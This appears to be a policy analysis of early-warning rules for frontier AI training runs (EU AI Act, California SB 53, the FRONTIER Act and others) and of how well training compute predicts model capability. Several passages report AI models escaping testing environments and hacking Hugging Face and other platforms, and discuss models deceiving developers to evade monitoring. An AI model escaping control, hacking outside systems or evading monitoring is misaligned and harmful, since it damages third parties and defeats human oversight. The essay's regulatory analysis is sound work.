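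The data centre reports could have given the earliest warning. The order covered clusters of connected chips with a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about a month. Officials who knew where these clusters were would have known which companies could attempt a very large run before any company had planned one.

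In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. On the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, a company would have had to report any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. The department would then have sent the company questions and given it 30 days to answer.

A company that planned well ahead would have given three to six months' notice. A run due to start on 1 October would have appeared in the April report, and one due to start on 1 November would have appeared in the July report. The proposal might have given no advance notice of runs planned in a hurry. A company that decided on 1 August to start training on 1 September could have waited until 15 October to report the run, which might have been half finished by then.

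The department would have kept the reports confidential, so only officials would have been warned. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, under which the maximum penalty for a wilful violation is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine would have been negligible for a company that could afford such a run, but the prison term might have deterred its executives.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposed rule. In June 2026 he signed a new order. *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as a pivot towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least on national security grounds. Congress has not written the old duty to report planned runs into law.

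### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer can dispute this, but must still notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

The second condition makes this an early warning rule because companies allocate computing resources in advance, as the Act's preamble notes. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asked developers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

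Suppose a developer decides on 4 January 2027 to start training a model on 1 April, using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for sale in Europe. It must notify the Commission by 18 January, more than ten weeks before training starts. A developer that plans a run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and later decides to add a long stage of reinforcement learning would have to notify the Commission only after the second decision, when the model might already be in use inside the company.

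The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means its training computation. The Commission therefore learns that a training run is coming and how large it is, but the developer doesn't have to forecast what the model will be able to do.

The public learns less than the Commission, which must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for adding a model after the developer's notice, so outsiders can't rely on the list to learn when new models are coming.

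The Act also has a gap for models that never reach the market. According to its preamble, the duties should not apply to a model that a developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that trained a model only to speed up its own research could argue that it did not have to give notice. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future models internal, so this exemption could cover some of the most capable models.

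The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the Commission finds a model that nobody has reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

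After release, developers must report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also includes testing duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computation. The law therefore covers a developer from the first day of the run, but it does not require a report at that point, and the developer may tell nobody about the run for months.

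The developer's first public duty is to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework explaining how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping the developer's control.

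Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these large companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the only routine report in the law from which officials can learn about an unreleased model.

The three-month reporting cycle limits the summaries' value as a warning. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. A summary covering that first day could have arrived as late as 24 May, almost seven weeks after Anthropic published the model's system card. The summaries also cover only assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company doesn't have to list its models or describe a large gain in an ability it considers harmless. California exempts the summaries from its public records law.

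The third kind of report is for a "critical safety incident", which developers must disclose within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the parameters needed to run a copy) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even without an injury, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

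A narrow definition can miss incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, which Mills blamed on unreleased models. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so California might never have received a report unless a model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the law mainly made it harder for these companies to drop those practices, and probably gave outsiders little new information.

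An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to publish a safety protocol before they began training a covered model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill would also have put duties on compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but dropped the duties before training.

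New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and calls for private periodic reports on internal use. The main difference for early warning is its shorter deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours according to CSIS. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws in June 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the state had enacted it by October, and groups all three state laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. IAPP names independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the others. Auditors can read documents the public will never see, which should make it harder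 for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. But an audit of past conduct can come too late to warn anyone about the next model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring much of this into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A month later, after the Hugging Face incident, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A revised version followed in November. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

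The July text has the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold as California's law and counts later training in the same way. It divides developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Public report at release, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a public framework, yearly audit, registration and reports on internal use |
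| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The registration duty would not require developers to report any training run, though it looks like the most promising provision for early warning. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement would contain only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. The department would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

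Under the bill, the release report must include information ranging from the languages a model supports to the results of risk assessments, but it too can leave out how much computation the developer used and when training began. These reports would therefore not build up a record of how the size of past runs related to the models' abilities, like the record that drugs' success rates are based on.

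Large developers would send the department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule with the department. All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill improves on California's law here because loss of control or theft of the weights would count even if nobody was hurt, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face would be more likely to be reported. Incident reports would go to the department and to any state attorney general who had opted in, but not to the public.

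The outside organisations that assess the very large developers would probably be the best source of warning. The bill would give them access to unredacted records, staff and systems, include internal use in their remit, and require them to report to the department at least every six months. An assessor with that access would probably hear about a large run before it started and could mention it to officials, but the bill does not oblige the developer to announce the run.

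If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The government could therefore halt a training run, but it would have no dependable way to learn that one was under way.

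The penalties are much higher than California's. A developer that broke the reporting rules would face up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a single report filed 100 days late could cost $100 million. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, which a company spending billions could easily ignore. But the bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the reporting rules.

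The Commerce Department could adjust the compute threshold by regulation, but only upwards. The bill directs it to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Those gains would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the department would have to ask Congress to do that.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would probably also stop states from requiring developers to report planned runs, because such a rule would be hard to separate from risk transparency.

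### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Its proposal set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Quartz, 2026), the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. It would cover the example model of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that the American laws leave out.

Four months later, Politico obtained a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it translated the June ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in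 the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The quality of that warning would depend on the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. He cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects such evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The companies would choose and pay the evaluators, though payment could not depend on the result. This objection seems right, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be less thorough.

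Officials would also find it harder to act on a warning. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). This test resembles the FRONTIER Act's, but the department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator.

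Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automating AI research. But the draft would not let the department set standards for evaluators, and it would override state laws. If the rules gave too little warning, only Congress could fix them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would revise the draft, and Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

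### The White House accord

The newest American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

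The accord has one advantage over the statutes. It covers named companies regardless of how many operations they use in training, so a developer can't avoid it by training a very capable model just below a threshold. But the announced deadlines concern auditors and internal controls, not telling officials about a planned run. A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure rather than a statutory fine. The accord could still help if the new auditors see training plans and the standards require them to pass on what they learn.

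### When the first report would arrive

To compare the rules, suppose that a developer decides on 4 January 2027 to begin a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 1 April. It starts using the model internally on 15 August and releases it in Europe and the United States on 1 December.

Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the developer would have reported the run on 15 January. Under the AI Act, it must notify the European Commission by 18 January. California could receive the first summary covering the model's internal use as late as 15 November, and the public would get a report by 1 December. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly reports would follow much the same timetable as California's. The Commission could know about the model ten months before the developer had to report it to any American authority.

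| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What first requires a report | Who receives it | Notice before training starts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 (10<sup>26</sup>) | Revoked; never final | A run planned within six months | Commerce Department | Yes, if planned early enough |
| EU AI Act (10<sup>25</sup>) | In force | Knowing that a model will cross the threshold | European Commission; public list later | Usually, for models meant for the EU market |
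| California SB 53 (10<sup>26</sup>) | In force | Assessing risks of internal use, an incident or release | State emergency office; public at release | No |
| New York RAISE Act (10<sup>26</sup>) | Takes effect January 2027 | Assessing risks of internal use, an incident or release | State office; public at release | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Mainly incidents and audits | State and auditors | No |
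| FRONTIER Act, July text (10<sup>26</sup>) | Not passed | Risks of internal use, an incident or release | Commerce Department; public at release | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill (10<sup>25</sup> in the June proposal) | Under revision | An evaluator finding an imminent risk | Commerce Department | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No report on individual runs announced | Outside auditors | No |

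A reporting duty works only if someone can tell when a developer ignores it. Outsiders can spot missing drug trial results because the trials are registered, but an unreported training run appears in no public register. The 2023 order partly addressed this by requiring reports on large data centres, which Belfield describes as a way to prevent undetected runs. The EU's notice requirement has no similar check, so the Commission relies largely on developers' own estimates and their fear of being fined.

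## How well training compute predicts capability

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that larger training runs produce more capable models, which was largely true for several years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that frontier AI was relatively easy to follow while scale was the main driver of capability. Frontier pretraining required so many chips and so much electricity that regulators could tell which companies were attempting it. They could also roughly predict from the size of a run how much better the new model would be.

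Compute also provides a signal before training begins, when there is no model to test. Unlike the claims in a press release, which a company can exaggerate, compute is hard to fake because carrying out 10<sup>26</sup> operations requires paying for them.

### What scaling laws predict

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to training runs of many sizes. During pretraining, a model predicts each next token in a text. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would have a loss of about 0.105.

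Loss falls smoothly as training computation, *C*, increases:

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup>

*E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. *A* and α are constants that a developer can estimate from small training runs. The 2022 results from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind imply that α is about 0.15 when a developer balances model size and the amount of data well. At that value, ten times as much compute removes 29% of the avoidable error, and a hundred times as much removes half.

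Developers trust these forecasts enough to plan with them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a loss forecast may not predict the one ability that matters to someone who maintains a bank's software.

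### Smooth errors and sudden abilities

A steady fall in average error can produce a much less steady gain on a task. Suppose that a task requires fifty tokens in a row, all of them correct, as a short piece of working code might. If the errors are independent and the average error per token is *L*, then:

chance of getting all *k* tokens right = e<sup>−*kL*</sup>

The table uses *k* = 50 and α = 0.15, and assumes that the error on this task has no floor.

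| Training operations | Average error per token | Tokens correct | All fifty correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.05 | 95% | 8% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.025 | 98% | 29% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.0125 | 99% | 54% |

The largest model gets a slightly higher share of tokens right than the smallest, but it produces working code more often than not, while the smallest is useless at that task.

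*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results wouldn't have predicted it. On three-digit addition, for example, models of several sizes scored close to zero before a larger one did far better. If many abilities appear this way, a government can't use the size of a training run to predict what the model will be able to do.

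Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tasks appeared under two measures, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the models improved smoothly. They also showed that with enough test questions, small models that seemed to score zero were right slightly more often than chance.

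In the example above, they would be right about the cause of the jump. The jump would still matter to the bank, because an attack program with 98% of its tokens correct probably doesn't run. Many of the abilities that governments worry about either work or don't, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters.

Their argument is more useful for forecasting. The negative logarithms of the success rates in the last column are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, each half the one before. Someone who measured the two smallest models accurately could have predicted the 54%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a similar pattern in real models. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law. Researchers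 had generally considered predictions of benchmark performance unreliable.

The method needs a suitable test, a series of smaller models built the same way, and enough attempts to measure rare successes. A model with a 0.7% success rate would succeed about seven times in a thousand attempts, and chance alone could easily make that four or ten. A developer can collect this data, but an outsider who receives only the number of operations can't, so the developer can predict some jumps that still surprise everyone else.

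### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by loss, or equivalently by perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

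He doesn't identify those abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers have predicted scores on particular benchmarks, but Yudkowsky's point seems right for the abilities that matter most. A company can know that its next model will be much better at predicting text without knowing that it will prove new theorems.

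The loss itself also became harder to predict from past trends. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier pace and one year at the later pace.

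Larger runs and better methods could each explain some of this acceleration. Speaking personally, a METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks that much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Loss would then be a better guide to capability than compute, because it improves when methods do. But OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that Ord could be right.

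### Reinforcement learning

Loss can hardly register what happens after pretraining, and much of the progress since 2024 happened there. Anthropic compared several models' pretraining loss with their scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
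|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

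These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. They show that pretraining compute alone is a poor guide to capability, but not how well total compute predicts it. California's total includes reinforcement learning, so enough of it would put a model over the threshold. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against thresholds, because it is larger than o3 and predicts text better but scored 12 points lower. California's law counts all operations equally, but an operation in one stage of training can evidently add much more capability than an operation in another.

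The new method also sped up progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among other models, the rise was 6 points a year. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. A register of training runs from early 2024 would have given no sign of this change unless it had also described the methods.

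Another such gain could come without any unusual pretraining run. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further post-training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That is a conjecture, but GPT-4o and o3 show that post-training can greatly improve a model while its loss barely changes.

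### Computation spent on the answer

A developer or user can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer or try more often. If a model succeeds on a fraction *q* of its attempts, and someone can check which attempts worked, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The real chance is probably lower, since a model that misunderstands a problem may fail in the same way every time. But the extra attempts take little compute. For a model with 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters that uses a million tokens per attempt, a hundred attempts take about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than two millionths of the 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> needed to train the example model in the previous section.

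No training threshold counts the operations a model uses to reason before it answers. These operations don't improve the model's loss either, because they leave the pretrained model's predictions of text unchanged. A single benchmark score can therefore be misleading unless readers know how much computation the model used to get it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the newsletter *AI #172*, recommends that developers at least report that amount with their scores.

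In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall. A model that looked harmless in a short test could become dangerous when someone runs thousands of copies for days, and there would be no new training run to report.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also train a model on text written by a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. The stronger model may have needed an enormous amount of computation to learn to solve hard problems, but a smaller model can pick up some of that skill with much less by training on the stronger model's worked solutions. The EU's count includes the computation used to write the text, but even that count would stay low, because writing the text takes far less computation than training the model that writes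 it.

Distillation probably matters more for the spread of abilities than for jumps at the frontier. If officials already know what the stronger model can do, a model trained with little compute to copy some of its skills shouldn't surprise them, though it may belong to a company they have never heard of. The exception is when the stronger model is secret. A company could keep it for internal use, train a smaller model on its output and release only the smaller one. The public would then see a model that is surprisingly good for its modest training run.

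### How fast a fixed line drifts

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the computation needed after *t* years is:

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes a ninth as many two years later, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then achieve what would have taken nine times as many two years earlier, but a report that gave only the run's size would not show the improvement.

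*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models. The estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because one is based on training compute, another is based on prices, and the third is an executive's guess.

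The figure also depends on what counts as performance. Epoch's estimate concerns how well models predict text, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025). The article's guess for the gain on that measure is slightly less than threefold a year. Its guess for useful work such as programming is about 4.5-fold a year, because developers were also improving reinforcement learning and data.

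| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed two years later for what took 10<sup>26</sup> | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 years |
| 4.5-fold | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 years |

The usual American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations dates from the executive order of October 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since, a developer in December 2026 needs only about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match what 10<sup>26</sup> would have achieved in October 2023, which is below the European threshold.

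A single yearly rate is a simplification. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better data, and that much of the measured improvement might come from a few changes that help large runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A regulator who applied the same correction to every developer would then overestimate what small developers can do or underestimate what large ones can do.

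By any estimate, the total efficiency gain over longer periods is large. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calculated that the computation needed to reproduce the pretraining of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had fallen by a factor of 170.

Developers know their current rates of improvement much better than anyone else does, and they have commercial reasons to keep them secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. That concern is reasonable, but such secrecy leaves outsiders to correct compute figures with rates that may be a year or more out of date.

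Unused algorithmic improvements could make the problem worse. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies agreed to limit their models' loss but kept improving their algorithms, they would build up improvements they had not yet used. When the limit ended, a company could use them all in one run. The same could happen whenever a company saves several new methods for its next big model. The company would report an ordinary number of operations for that run, even though the gain in capability was unusually large.

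### Claude models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many had used considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training, and that it applied to most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

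Most of a company's releases in any year could easily be small, cheap models that nobody would expect to exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. But McCandlish was saying that some models below that line had also been among the most capable available, which is what matters for a threshold. In California, a developer doesn't have to publish a report when it releases such a model, even if the company is large enough for the law to cover it.

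McCandlish did not say which models he meant or how far below the line they were. Vladimir Nesov, a regular commentator on AI training, replied to backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it, and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. These are guesses. He had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but now thought it might have taken about a quarter of that. If careful outsiders can be wrong by a factor of four, they can't tell which models a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold covers.

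Training compute is no easier to estimate for the largest models. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, based on the chips that Anthropic probably had and three months of training. Nesov's reply uses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Fable 5, a model of the same class. Such estimates are difficult partly because they depend on the precision of the arithmetic used in training, which developers rarely disclose. Chips carry out at least twice as many operations in the same time when they use less precise formats.

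backslashN called the news really bad for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute, because a dangerous model might fit on chips that nobody was watching. Nesov thought this depended on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. On his figures, the improvements of 2026 cut the cost of a model like Fable 5 to about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is still a very large run. But if efficiency tripled once more, the cost would be about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the American laws would no longer cover a model that strong.

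Mythos does count in favour of compute as a signal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the capability index rose about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A rise of that size took roughly six months at the earlier pace. Both outside estimates put Mythos-class models well above 10<sup>26</sup>, so one of the clearest capability jumps of 2026 probably came from a run that a notice to regulators would have shown to be unusually large.

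### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, but California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

California requires developers to report an event only if the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the event fits the law's narrow definition of an incident. If a model below that threshold broke into another company's systems, the law would not require the developer to report it, however serious the damage. Lowering the threshold alone would not extend the requirement to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the definition would probably still exclude it.

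OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November the state published recommendations that would widen incident reporting and require independent safety testing at all stages of training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. With that many cases, an incident rule that depends on the size of the training run looks hard to defend, because an escape is better evidence of what a model can do than the number of operations used to train it.

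### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is meant to select a few models for closer examination, not to measure danger, and that direct tests then establish what those models can do. Such a filter is objective and easy to apply, and it can be used before the model exists. It also spares thousands of small developers from paperwork. On this view, a threshold that includes some harmless models does little damage, because testing will show that they are harmless.

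This answers the complaint that compute is imprecise, but not the complaint that it misses important models. Later tests can correct a false alarm, but they can't find a model that the filter never passed on:

share of important models found = (share above the line) × (share of those that the tests catch)

If half of the models that advance the frontier fall below the compute threshold, even perfect tests of the models above it will find only half of them. Missing models is a worse fault in a filter than letting too many through, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold now misses some.

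A lower threshold would help for a while. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, like the EU's and the one Anthropic proposed in June, would probably include many of the Claude models that the American laws miss. But if efficiency triples each year, cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets only 2.1 years of gains, and if it grows 4.5-fold, only 1.5 years. Legislators could make the threshold fall automatically each year, but after a few years it would cover many developers. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousand chips that each sustain 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could finish a run of that size in under twelve days. Most models above that threshold would be far from the frontier, and the reports on the important ones would be harder to pick out.

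A trigger based on the company avoids many of these problems. A law covering every new model from any developer that spends heavily on AI would include models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, models strengthened by reinforcement learning and models kept for internal use. Officials wouldn't have to know how many operations each model took, and the few companies at the frontier are easy to identify.

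SB 53 once came closer to this approach. Legislators added a revenue test of $100 million to the compute test to avoid burdening small startups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, they responded to opponents' concerns by raising the figure to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to make certain adjustments by regulation. The revenue test now only determines which developers above the compute threshold have heavier duties, so it can't bring in a model below the threshold.

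Newer Californian proposals rely more on the characteristics of the company to decide which developers to cover. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations as just one of several possible signs of a major developer. Others include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 staff working on AI. In December 2026 the state's Attorney General and a senator introduced a bill that would require monthly safety reports from the five fastest-moving AI companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A fixed number of companies doesn't become outdated as a fixed number of operations does, but someone has to decide which companies are moving fastest, and the sixth may be moving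 almost as fast as the fifth.

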